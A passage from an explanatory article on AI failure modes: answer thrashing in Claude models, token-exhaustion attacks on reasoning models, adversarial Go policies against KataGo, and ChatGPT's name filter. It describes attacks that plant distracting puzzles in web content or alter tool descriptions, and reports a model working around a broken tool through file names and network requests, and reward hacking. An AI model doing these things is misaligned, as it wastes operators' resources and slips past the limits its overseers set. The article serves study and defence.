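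Anthropic found evidence for this explanation inside the model. Researchers used an attribution graph, which traces an output back to the internal features that contributed to it. A feature is a pattern of activity that researchers associate with a particular concept or effect. The graph traced the answer "48" to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model was reading the problem, before it had calculated anything. The researchers also used an activation oracle, a language model that describes another model's internal activity in words. One of its descriptions of the activity at a token in the problem included the phrase "the standard answer is 48". Both results suggest that the model had memorised the wrong answer, though they come from a single transcript.

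Anthropic did not observe this kind of distressed behaviour in ordinary pilot use and does not expect it to occur often outside training. That expectation is plausible when wrong labels cause the behaviour, since a user would have to ask about one of the mislabelled problems to trigger it.

### The later report on Claude Mythos Preview

Wrong labels are only part of the explanation. In the system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that thrashing also occurred with other material, such as variable names in program code, which no answer key had rewarded. Anthropic now suspects that memorised sequences in general can cause the problem, much as a programmer might type a familiar name out of habit when the program needs a different one.

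Thrashing occurred in around 0.01% of training transcripts, and was about 70% less frequent in Mythos Preview than in Opus 4.6. The model usually recovered and gave the correct answer in the text meant for the user. Occasionally it gave up and returned something empty, such as a list with no entries. This can be harder to spot than an outburst in capital letters, because an empty list looks like a normal result to any program that receives it.

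### A missing token and a competing habit

In both cases the model names its mistake and then repeats it, but the causes differ. With the seahorse, the model has no output for what it has computed. This is the reverse of a glitch token, which is a vocabulary entry that the model hardly learned. With the triangle, the model can write 24 and does so repeatedly. It has learned a method of calculation and a memorised answer that conflicts with it, and it usually writes the memorised answer where the result belongs.

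Randomness should therefore affect the two failures differently. No temperature setting can produce a seahorse emoji. But if 24 had a 30% probability at the decisive point, five independent attempts would have an 83% chance of producing it at least once (1 − 0.7⁵). Attempts within one reply are not independent, however. Each "48" already in the text, including those in the complaints, may make another more likely. A new conversation would remove those copies, but not the memorised answer.

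The remedies also differ. Developers can teach a model that the seahorse emoji does not exist. For thrashing, they can correct the labels, which should help with cases like the triangle but not with the variable names.

### Panic, frustration and other features

Anthropic also looked for signs of emotion in Opus 4.6's internal activity. It used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the hidden states down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers infer what a feature represents from the texts that activate it most strongly and the tokens it makes more probable.

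A feature that Anthropic associates with panic and anxiety was active during answer thrashing, but also in many other long chains of reasoning in which the model expressed no distress. Anthropic estimates that the feature was active in about 0.5% of training episodes, excluding cases where the activity seemed spurious. If the rate of thrashing was 0.01% for Mythos Preview, and that was 70% lower than for Opus 4.6, then Opus 4.6's rate was about 0.03%. By these rough estimates, episodes in which the feature was active were about 15 times as common as episodes with thrashing.

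Another feature, related to apologies for slips of the tongue or typing errors, was active in many of the thrashing transcripts. A frustration feature was active in some of them, and also when the model was stuck but not thrashing. In one example, the model kept arriving at *I* = *I* while trying to evaluate an integral *I*. It wrote "ANOTHER TAUTOLOGY!!" and then called the problem's symmetry amazing, so it sounded at least as amused as frustrated.

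Anthropic averaged Mythos Preview's internal activity over 40 examples of thrashing. Activity for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose sharply when the model first wrote the wrong answer, stayed high while the thrashing continued, and returned to normal when the model recovered. Activity for "safe", "content" and "calm" did the opposite.

Similar patterns appeared when the obstacle was outside the model. In one test, a tool for running commands returned no output, and Mythos Preview made 847 attempts to get around the problem. It tried to pass information through file names and network requests, and left comments such as "This is getting desperate" in its code. The "frustrated" representation peaked during the first failures, while "desperate" rose more slowly. Towards the end, "sorry" increased as the model drafted and redrafted an apology.

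### Why Anthropic treats this as a question of welfare

Anthropic is uncertain whether a model can have wellbeing, but considers it possible and looks for behaviour that might be relevant. It describes answer thrashing as one of the more concerning findings for Opus 4.6 because the model's words and internal features both pointed to negative emotions.

When Anthropic interviewed Opus 4.6 before its release, the model called thrashing a plausible source of bad experience, if it has experiences. One instance argued that suffering would make sense in a system that computes one thing and is compelled to do another. The argument is worth considering on its merits, but it is weak evidence of what the model experiences. In some of the interviews, Anthropic had given the model a draft of the system card, which may have included Anthropic's account of thrashing. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* also shows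 how readily a model invents an explanation for an error in its own text without knowing the cause.

The features do not settle whether the model feels anything either. A panic feature may represent the concept of panic, which a model needs in order to write about a frightened character or continue an angry outburst. During thrashing, the model writes text that sounds upset, so features for negative emotions should become active whether or not it feels anything. The panic feature is also active in calm transcripts, which suggests that it does more than reflect the emotion in the text. It could be tracking difficulty or repeated failure, for example, in which case it would be useful for detecting trouble but would not measure suffering.

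Anthropic has used signs of negative emotion to find and fix badly framed training tasks. In some transcripts, features such as "desperate" also became more active before the model engaged in reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly. Researchers can strengthen or weaken these features to test whether they contribute to that behaviour or only accompany it, and the answer doesn't depend on whether the model has experiences.

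## Prompts written to make a model run as long as possible

Most of the long outputs described so far were accidents, but an attacker can also cause them deliberately. Every token takes computing time, so prompts written to produce the longest possible replies can make a system unavailable or expensive to run. This is a form of denial of service. Traditional denial-of-service attacks flood a server with requests, whereas here each request is short and looks ordinary but causes a large amount of work. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, compare this to older attacks that send a program the rare inputs on which its algorithm is slowest.

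### What a long reply costs

Researchers often measure such an attack by its amplification ratio, which is the number of tokens the model writes, including its reasoning, divided by the number in the prompt. The main recent study is *ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In its most effective setting, prompts of 181 tokens led to replies of 18,759 tokens on average, a ratio of about 104.

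At GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens, such a reply costs 94 cents. The same models used an average of 1,158 tokens to answer a simple factual question, which would cost about 6 cents. Ten thousand attack prompts would cost about $9,380, compared with $579 for ten thousand simple questions. The operator's own costs are probably lower than these prices.

An attacker who pays by the token gains nothing, because they pay for the long replies themselves. The attack makes sense against a service that offers a free trial or charges a flat monthly fee. If the fee were $20, the 22nd such reply would bring the total cost of the replies above the fee.

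A high amplification ratio does not necessarily mean a lot of computation. The study's best-known figure, 286.7, comes from shorter prompts of about 60 tokens, which led to replies of only 17,096 tokens. Even the simple factual questions had a ratio of 36. Gu and colleagues object that the ratio compares a reply with its own prompt instead of with a normal reply. Comparing it with a normal reply is more useful to an operator.

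Long replies also take more work per token, because each new token attends to all the earlier ones. If the prompt has *p* tokens and the reply has *n*, the number of attention weights that each head computes while writing the reply is:

*pn* + *n*(*n* + 1)/2

With a 100-token prompt, this comes to about 600,000 attention weights for a 1,000-token reply and 202 million for a 20,000-token reply. The second reply is 20 times as long but needs about 336 times as many weights. Much of the other computation grows only in proportion to length, so the total increases by a smaller factor.

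### Sponge examples

Research on these attacks began before chatbots became popular. In 2020, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced sponge examples, inputs that make a neural network use as much energy or time as possible. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* explains that two inputs of the same size can take very different amounts of energy and time to process.

The architecture and the number of tokens normally determine the work in a forward pass, but some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. In many networks, a neuron outputs zero whenever the sum of its inputs is negative. A sponge example makes as few neurons as possible output zero, so the chip can skip fewer multiplications. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) describes two ways to find such images. One starts from random images and improves them by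 simulated evolution, while the other needs access to the model's internals. The extra work has an upper limit, because the chip never has to do more than the full set of multiplications. Gu and colleagues point out that ordinary graphics processors generally don't skip the zeros.

With language models, an attacker can also increase the number of tokens. Two texts with the same number of characters can split into different numbers of tokens, and one may lead to a much longer output. This probably explains why sponge examples worked better on language models than on vision models. According to *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), sponge examples raised energy use and delay in language models by a factor of about 30. Gu and colleagues report that the delay in a translation system rose from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds.

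### Delaying the end token

Later attacks targeted the end token directly. NMTSloth, an attack on translation models, searches for tiny changes to a sentence that make the model select the end token later. Gu and colleagues report that changing a single character or token increased the response time by 85% to 3,153% on ordinary processors. Such large increases were possible because the models allowed much longer outputs than a typical translation needs. Of 1,455 public translation models, 1,370 had a limit between 500 and 600 tokens.

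A simplified model shows how the cap affects such an attack. Suppose that the end token has the same probability *q* at every step and that the cap is *M* tokens. The expected length of the reply is then:

(1 − (1 − *q*)^*M*)/*q*

If the model's chance of stopping at each token, *q*, is 1 in 200 and the operator caps output at 2,000 tokens, the expected length is 200 tokens. An attacker who reduces *q* to 1 in 4,000 would get 4,000 tokens on average without a cap, which is 20 times as many. With the cap, the average is 1,574, or about 8 times as many. The factor can't exceed 10, however small the attacker makes *q*. Results such as "20 times longer" therefore depend partly on the operator's cap.

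Engorgio, a later attack, searches for prompts that suppress the end token in chatbots. With full access to an open model, it produced replies 2 to 13 times as long as normal, usually more than 90% of the permitted length. Prompts made for one model also worked on versions derived from it, but the replies were only 1.5 to 2.5 times as long as normal. When Liu and colleagues tried Engorgio on ten other models, replies averaged between 282 and 731 tokens, shorter than for a simple factual question. The prompts are meaningless strings that exploit the details of a particular model, so their poor transfer is unsurprising.

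An attack called LoopLLM tries to start a repetition loop instead, because control over the end token weakens as the text grows. But loops are easy to recognise. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of runaway output unbounded drift and distinguishes it from overthinking, in which the model stays on the task but does far more work than is useful. Overthinking is harder to detect because it looks like ordinary work on a hard problem.

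### Attacks on reasoning models

Overthinking is easy to provoke in reasoning models, because they are supposed to write more when a problem is harder. An attacker doesn't need to interfere with the end token, and may not even need to contact the model. In an attack called OverThink, the attacker puts distracting problems into public web content, and an application that reads the content uses up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens. Gu and colleagues note that the user still gets a correct answer, so checking answer quality would not reveal the attack. They also describe an attack on agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. The attacker changed only the written descriptions of the tools, which led agents into chains of more than 60,000 tokens and multiplied the cost of a request by up to 658.

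In February 2026, Liu and colleagues automated the search for short prompts that cause long reasoning. They trained a small language model to write puzzles, rewarding it for puzzles that were likely to take long to solve and that differed from one another. Measuring the reasoning time directly would have been slow, taking between 23 and 191 seconds per puzzle in one series, so they trained a second, much smaller network to predict the length of the reasoning from an open model's hidden state after it had read the puzzle. On new puzzles, the correlation between predicted and actual length was 0.56, where 1 would be perfect. The length can therefore be partly predicted before the model writes anything, which could help operators as well as attackers.

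The researchers tested the puzzles on ten models and ran each prompt three times. The table gives the average number of tokens per reply, with problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics contest for comparison.

| Model | Simple factual questions | AIME problems | ReasoningBomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (no reasoning mode) | 195 | 3,738 | 4,148 |
| Kimi-K2 (no reasoning mode) | 48 | 3,325 | 2,688 |
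| DeepSeek-R1 | 791 | 18,136 | 21,538 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 947 | 17,760 | 30,924 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 4,464 | 23,191 | 28,537 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1,328 | 17,104 | 22,597 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1,394 | 12,662 | 24,024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 401 | 9,591 | 24,701 |
| GPT-5 | 1,232 | 2,222 | 6,783 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 781 | 11,534 | 21,646 |
| Average | 1,158 | 11,926 | 18,759 |

On average, the attack produced 16 times as many tokens as a simple question but only 1.6 times as many as a contest problem. The special training also made less difference than the headline figures suggest. The researchers asked a model of the same kind without this training for difficult puzzles, and its best set produced 13,904 tokens on average, about three quarters as many as the attack.

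The results for the three commercial models are less certain. To avoid burdening the services, the researchers tested them on only 15 attack puzzles and 3 contest problems, a tenth of each larger set. Newer versions have since replaced all three models.

The replies eventually ended. In two demonstrations on DeepSeek's website, the model generated reasoning for more than ten minutes before answering. It gave a fluent but wrong answer in one, an invented word, and correctly answered in the other that the puzzle had no solution.

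### Hard puzzles, not paradoxes

Unlike Captain Kirk's method, ReasoningBomb's prompts do not depend on self-reference. To make each set of 150 puzzles varied, Liu and colleagues requested 10 under each of 15 headings. One heading was recursive or self-referential problems, and another was paradoxes and contradictions. The rest were subjects such as geometry, timetables, probability and codes. The 15 examples in the study are ordinary hard puzzles or puzzles with conditions that nothing can satisfy, and none refers to itself.

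The study doesn't report results separately for each heading, so it can't show whether the self-referential puzzles kept the model running longer than the others. Other evidence suggests that self-reference alone doesn't prolong replies very effectively. Few answers in Bae's tests reached the token cap, although many of the prompts were circular. A well-known paradox may even reduce the model's work, because it can recognise the paradox and give the standard explanation. A puzzle with many conditions gives the model far more combinations to check.

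### Long reasoning without an attacker

Honest users can cause overthinking by leaving out information the model needs. For example, a user might ask how much Anna pays for apples at 50 cents each but forget to say how many she buys. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) reports that reasoning models wrote two to four times as many tokens for such questions as for complete ones. They often identified early on that something was missing, but kept rereading the question and guessing what the user meant. Models without reasoning training gave short answers and quickly pointed out the gap.

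The extra reasoning was therefore of little use. This may be because reasoning models are trained mostly on problems that have an answer, so training rarely rewards them for responding that a problem has none. If so, training on incomplete questions should help, and it would also reduce the compute used on some of the unsolvable attack puzzles.

An unusual layout can have a similar effect. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), Nemotron-7B wrote an average of 27,000 tokens on one type of rearranged mathematics problem and solved none of them. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B, that never finished reasoning on a noticeable share of even ordinary test prompts. The testers had to end the reasoning phase after 32,000 tokens, a limit they call arbitrary. Larger models in the same families stopped much more reliably.

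### Token caps

Of the usual defences, only a token cap guarantees a maximum amount of computation per reply. With a cap, the operator doesn't need to predict which prompts will produce very long replies. The halting problem makes such prediction impossible in general for programs that run without a limit. The cap has to include the hidden reasoning, because a limit on the visible answer alone would leave most of the computation unlimited.

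Liu and colleagues simulated a server that handles one request at a time and receives 10% of its requests from attackers.

| Token cap | Fall in honest requests handled per minute | Share of computing time used by attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 28.5% | 27.4% |
| 8,192 | 34.1% | 43.0% |
| 16,384 | 44.7% | 57.2% |
| 32,768 | 49.8% | 64.3% |

A lower cap limits the damage, but it also cuts off honest users with hard problems. DeepSeek-R1 needed 18,136 tokens on average for an AIME problem, so even a cap of 16,384 would interrupt many of its solutions. The user would then get no answer, or one based on unfinished reasoning, and the operator would still pay for the tokens.

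The simulation probably exaggerates the attackers' share, because all the honest requests were simple factual questions. If attackers send a fraction *f* of the requests and each takes *r* times as long as an honest one, their share of the computing time is:

*fr*/(*fr* + 1 − *f*)

With *f* = 0.1 and *r* = 16, this gives 64%, almost exactly the simulated result for the highest cap. If all the honest users were solving contest problems, *r* would be about 1.6 and the share would fall to 15%. Real servers also process many requests together. Gu and colleagues cite tests on such servers in which longer replies alone did less harm than attacks on the shared memory and the system that schedules requests.

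Raising the cap may not help much when a model is stuck. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) describes reply lengths as falling into two groups. Some models that fail to finish enter a loop and use up any budget they get, so a higher cap mainly makes these replies more expensive.

### Budgets for each user

An operator can also limit how many tokens each user may consume in a day. Many subscriptions limit the number of messages instead, so a reply of 50 tokens counts the same as one of 30,000. At the average lengths in the table of models, a daily limit of 500,000 tokens would allow 431 simple questions, 41 contest problems or 26 attack puzzles. At $50 per million tokens, one account could cost the operator at most $25 a day.

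A token budget for each user is fairer than a low cap because a user can still spend much of the budget on one difficult problem. But someone who works on difficult problems all day will run out much sooner than someone who asks for recipes, even if neither intends any harm. Attackers can also open several accounts, so the budget limits the total damage only if new accounts are hard to get. It doesn't protect an application's owner from distracting problems on a web page, because the tokens spent on them count against an innocent user.

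### Prompt filters

Filters work well against meaningless strings. Liu and colleagues combined a test for improbable text with a second check, in which GPT-4o judged whether a prompt was meant to waste computing power. Together, the two checks flagged every Engorgio prompt but only 0.2% of the ReasoningBomb prompts. When GPT-4o also inspected the first 2,000 tokens of each reply, the detection rate for ReasoningBomb rose only to 1.6%, close to the 1.1% of replies to legitimate maths contest problems that were wrongly flagged.

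The test was not especially demanding, however. It used only replies from Qwen3-32B, and GPT-4o's instructions listed puzzles and complex reasoning tasks as normal requests. It also judged each prompt separately. An operator looking at a whole account could notice that it sends only long-running puzzles, though a student preparing for a contest might do the same. A stricter filter would catch more attacks, but it would also refuse more of the difficult questions that people use reasoning models to answer.

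Liu and colleagues also propose that operators detect prompts similar to known attacks and reuse stored results. Reusing only the computation for the prompt would save little work, since the prompt has perhaps 60 tokens and the reply has thousands. Returning a stored answer would avoid nearly all the computation, but a similar puzzle may have a different answer.

### Stopping useless reasoning early

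A more selective defence is to monitor the reasoning and intervene when it stops making progress. The loop detector by Duan and colleagues does this for repetition, but it raises many false alarms. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents RADAR, a system that also tries to detect excessive reflection, in which the model keeps reconsidering the same points in different words. RADAR tracks how much attention the model gives to the prompt compared with its own output, and how similarly it distributes attention over the words that occur in both.

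A classifier uses these signals to assign the reasoning to one of four states: a direct answer, useful reflection, excessive reflection or a persistent loop. It scored 89.8% on a standard accuracy measure, averaged over five models. When it detects either of the last two states with enough confidence, the software shifts the model's attention back towards a normal pattern instead of ending the reply. This reduced the share of replies that looped by 9.8 percentage points on average and largely preserved performance on normal requests.

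A mistake therefore does less harm to an honest user than it would with a cap, because the model can continue. But the method requires access to the model's attention, so only whoever runs the model can use it. The boundary between useful and excessive reflection is also clearest in hindsight. A model that returns to the same step for the fifth time may be wasting tokens or about to find an error in its reasoning. When the signals are unclear, an operator could let the reasoning continue at a lower priority, so that a user with a hard problem waits longer but still gets an answer.

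## Circular groups that defeat superhuman Go programs

An input can defeat an AI system without containing any language. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one, and later programs are far stronger. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program that loses to human amateurs but wins more than 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time.

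### Groups, liberties and capture

The players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of one colour connected along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A single stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, and two adjacent stones there have six. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and removes all its stones.

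An eye is an empty point that a group encloses. The opponent cannot usefully play there unless the move takes the group's last liberty. A group with two eyes is permanently safe because the opponent cannot fill both in one move. If two groups surround each other and neither has two eyes, each side tries to capture the other first, and the group with more liberties usually survives.

KataGo's neural network estimates which moves in a position are promising and how likely each player is to win. A search procedure then plays out the promising moves and applies the network to the positions that follow. Researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before it moves. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits. KataGo learned through self-play, training its network on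 the results of games against itself.

### An opponent trained only to exploit KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary by having it play fixed versions of KataGo. It started against early, weak versions and moved on to a stronger one whenever it won often enough. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights.

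The first adversary got KataGo to pass while a few stray enemy stones still stood in KataGo's territory, then passed too, which ended the game. Under the scoring rules for computer Go, KataGo got no points for that territory. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the same adversary lost all 1,000 games.

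They repeated the training against this protected version, and the second adversary found a deeper weakness. It places a small group where KataGo will surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from the outside and gradually takes away its liberties. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo has many chances to save the ring but does not use them. For most of the game, the network estimates KataGo's chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture, when the game is already lost.

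The table shows how often the second adversary won against KataGo without the extra rule about passing.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

More search helps, but 10 million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The search uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches, so it may have to look ahead almost to the capture before it corrects the mistake.

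Training the second adversary took about 2,220 days of computing on one graphics processor, 14% as much as training KataGo took. That is a lot of computing, but an attacker has to do it only once.

### Other programs and a human imitator

Without any further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs should win almost none. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because it predicted the other programs' moves as if they were KataGo's. David Wu, who created KataGo, tried ring positions on both programs and on a third, MiniGo. In a comment on the forum post *Go has been un-solved*, he reports that all three misjudged the positions badly.

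People can use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in 14 of 15 games on a public Go server. He played without computer help, according to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*. *Human games*, another page of the researchers' website, also records wins against KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each, and 6 wins in 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits.

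Pelrine even won after giving the KataGo bot nine handicap stones, which are extra stones placed at the start. Wang and colleagues note that a human professional with this advantage would beat practically any opponent. Other players have since used circular groups to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and Tencent's FineArt. The weakness is therefore general, and a person can understand and exploit it without relying on one memorised sequence of moves.

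### Why a ring might mislead the network

Wu proposed an explanation in the same forum discussion. KataGo's network is convolutional, which means that each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points. To count the liberties of a long group, such a network could pass partial counts from stone to stone, one step per layer. Let ℓᵢ be the number of liberties that stone *i* contributes. In a straight row, the count arriving from the left is *a*ᵢ and the count arriving from the right is *b*ᵢ:

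*a*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ₋₁ + ℓᵢ₋₁

*b*ᵢ = *b*ᵢ₊₁ + ℓᵢ₊₁

Both counts start from zero at the ends of the row, so *a*ᵢ + ℓᵢ + *b*ᵢ includes every liberty exactly once. A similar method works for groups with branches. But a ring has no ends, so the counts keep circulating. If a ring of 24 stones has 6 liberties, then after 24 steps each count has gone round once and includes all 6, so the total is at least 12. After 48 steps, the total is at least 24. The network would then treat a ring in serious danger as one with plenty of time.

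To avoid this, the network would have to track where each liberty came from, which is harder to learn. Training also provides few examples that require it. Wu estimates that large, vulnerable rings occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, and he was more than 70% confident that convolution combined with rare examples is the main cause.

Several observations support this explanation. When Wu edited positions to break the ring but kept the inner group surrounded, the misjudgement disappeared. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a ring and one without. The activity was similar up to layer 25, but a few parts of layer 26 responded very differently. Later training on ring positions changed the same parts, which suggests they are involved in the mistake.

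The network may not literally miscount liberties. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a study of Leela Zero, notes that KataGo receives liberty counts as part of its input. In a comment on that study, Wu suggests that networks track something vaguer, such as how many moves the opponent would realistically need for a capture. He also suspects that they make the same error with eyes. That would explain the extreme confidence, since a network that counts one eye twice would treat the group as having two, and a group with two eyes is safe whatever surrounds it.

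The ring resembles the circular statements that Bae gave to language models, but there is no evidence that the two failures have a common cause.

### Three defences and the attacks that broke them

Tseng and colleagues tested whether a Go program can be defended against such attacks. They judged each defence by training new adversaries against it, because a program may learn to beat one attacker without losing the weakness that attacker exploited.

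KataGo's developers had already tried the first defence. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of self-play games from positions with rings, and later raised this to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network, even when the network used only 32 visits. But after more training, the adversary won 47% of its games against the same network at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

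Tseng and colleagues found that networks from December 2023 and May 2024 were also vulnerable, although the developers had added positions from newer attacks in between. One adversary exploited a different mistake with the "gift attack". KataGo lets its opponent capture two stones, apparently to take one back, but Go's rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture.

For the second defence, the researchers trained KataGo and the adversary in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. It quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against that adversary, and it usually kept its defences against the earlier ones. The researchers then tested the final version of KataGo against the last adversary and a new one from outside the nine rounds.

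The third defence replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, whose attention mechanism can connect distant points of the board within one layer. This program reached the level of top human players with 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals. It still lost to circular groups, which suggests that convolution alone did not cause the problem.

The table gives the results of the new attacks. The 27% comes from *Adversarial policies in Go*.

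| Defence | Attack | KataGo's or the transformer's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, last adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, new adversary | 512 | 81% |
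| Nine rounds | Ring, new adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

These rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the attackers had different amounts of training and their victims used different amounts of search. The nine rounds did provide some protection. The new adversary needed less than 5% of its victim's training compute to win 81% of games when the victim searched with 512 visits, but it hardly ever won at 4,096 visits.

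The transformer's defeat counts against the part of Wu's theory that concerns convolution. The part about rare examples is unaffected, because the transformer also learned from self-play. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely remaining cause. When a program plays only copies of itself, its opponents misjudge rings in the same way, so they rarely exploit the mistake. In theory, idealised forms of self-play lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo's training evidently falls far short of that. The experiment doesn't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

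All three defences have to handle a huge variety of rings, which differ in size, in the shape of the group inside, and in the number of eyes and liberties on each side. A network that has learned to handle one kind of ring may fail on another, even if a person who understood the idea would hardly notice the difference. Finding new attacks also took 18 times as much computing as the defence over the nine rounds. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest looking for faster ways to generate varied attacks, or training a program against a whole population of different opponents.

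### Go programs in 2025 and 2026

In *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, a Go Magic interview published in March 2026, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. But he calls the issue "still unsolved", because no one knows how to make a network reliable on every kind of ring. Adding examples by hand leaves rare combinations on which KataGo still fails.

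Alternating convolutional layers with transformer layers may reduce the weakness. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this design in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, using 24 recorded games by the original adversary. The estimated probability of a successful attack was 24%, compared with 70% for a purely convolutional network. But recorded games don't test whether an adversary could adapt to the new network, and every defence that Tseng and colleagues tested also did well against old attacks.

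The KataGo project released stronger networks in March and April 2026, and its newest ones use transformers. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement by a company that sells Go analysis, reports fewer errors in complicated fights. Nobody seems to have published tests of the ring attack against these networks. The old adversary would probably lose to them, but a newly trained one might well win, since new adversaries have beaten every version that researchers have trained them to attack.

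In ordinary play, even the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, took a handicap against KataGo. He beat it by two games to one in July 2026, starting each game with a two-stone advantage worth about 18 points. He chose this format because humans "simply cannot beat AI in an even game", as Son quotes him in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) describes his play in the deciding game as calm and territorial, and does not mention a ring.

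### Average strength and the worst case

The world's best player needed a two-stone head start to win a match, while an amateur who knew the weakness could give an earlier version of KataGo nine stones and still win. The program can therefore play very well in normal games and still play very badly when an opponent chooses the positions.

A short calculation shows how the two can differ so much. Suppose that a program wins a share *w* of its normal games and a share *v* of games with a dangerous ring, and that such rings occur in a share *f* of all games. Its overall win rate is:

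(1 − *f*)*w* + *fv*

If *w* is 99%, *v* is 0 and *f* is 0.1%, the overall win rate is 98.9%. The weakness lowers the win rate by only a tenth of a percentage point, so few tests would detect it and training would do little to correct it. But *f* stays small only if nobody tries to increase it. An attacker who can produce a ring in every game raises *f* to 1, and the program's win rate falls to *v*.

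Elo ratings, which are common in chess and Go, also hide the problem. They give each player a single number and predict results from the difference. The adversary's 97.3% win rate against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 620 points, which would rank it far above KataGo, but amateurs who rank far below KataGo can beat the adversary. A single scale cannot represent these results because they form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors.

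Some people conclude that KataGo was never superhuman. The forum post by David Wu's interlocutor, now titled *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, argues that a player who wins by knowing something the opponent does not has won fairly. Critics reply that people did not find the weakness without help, because finding it took a computer and a large amount of training. Both descriptions fit the facts, and the disagreement is mostly about whether a "superhuman" program has to beat typical opponents or all of them.

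Strong average play does offer some assurance. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, apparently without anyone exploiting its weakness with circular groups, so an opponent who does not know about the weakness is unlikely to benefit from it. Some weakness was also to be expected, because Go is too complex for perfect play. But strong average play did not guarantee that the remaining mistakes would be hard to exploit, or subtle enough for a human to make them too.

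How far this applies to other AI systems is uncertain. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Their attacker could also practise against a copy that never changed, and a program that kept learning during the attack might be harder to beat. In other respects, a reliable system should be easy to build for Go, because the rules are fixed, an attacker can only place a stone or pass, and self-play trains the program against a competitive opponent. A chatbot has to handle almost any text, and its ordinary training includes far less deliberate opposition.

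## Crashes and garbled text caused by the surrounding software

Unlike KataGo's mistakes with rings, some of the most dramatic chatbot failures have nothing to do with what the model learned. A chatbot consists of many programs. When a user sends a message, one program chooses a server, another splits the text into tokens, and an inference engine runs the forward passes. A sampling routine then picks each token, and filters may check the text before the user sees it. A forward pass turns whatever tokens it receives into probabilities, so a literal crash has to come from the other programs or the hardware.

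### The names ChatGPT could not say

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not answer the question "Who is David Mayer?" The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) describes how ChatGPT stopped partway through its reply, erased what it had written, and displayed "I'm unable to produce a response." The names Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza had the same effect.

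Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributes ChatGPT's failure on these names to a hard-coded filter, a fixed rule that checks the model's output for them. Some users suspected a glitch token, but the article reports that the names caused no trouble when programmers used OpenAI's models directly through its API. ChatGPT stopped in the middle of a reply because the filter could react only after the model had written the name, when the user could already see the beginning of the answer.

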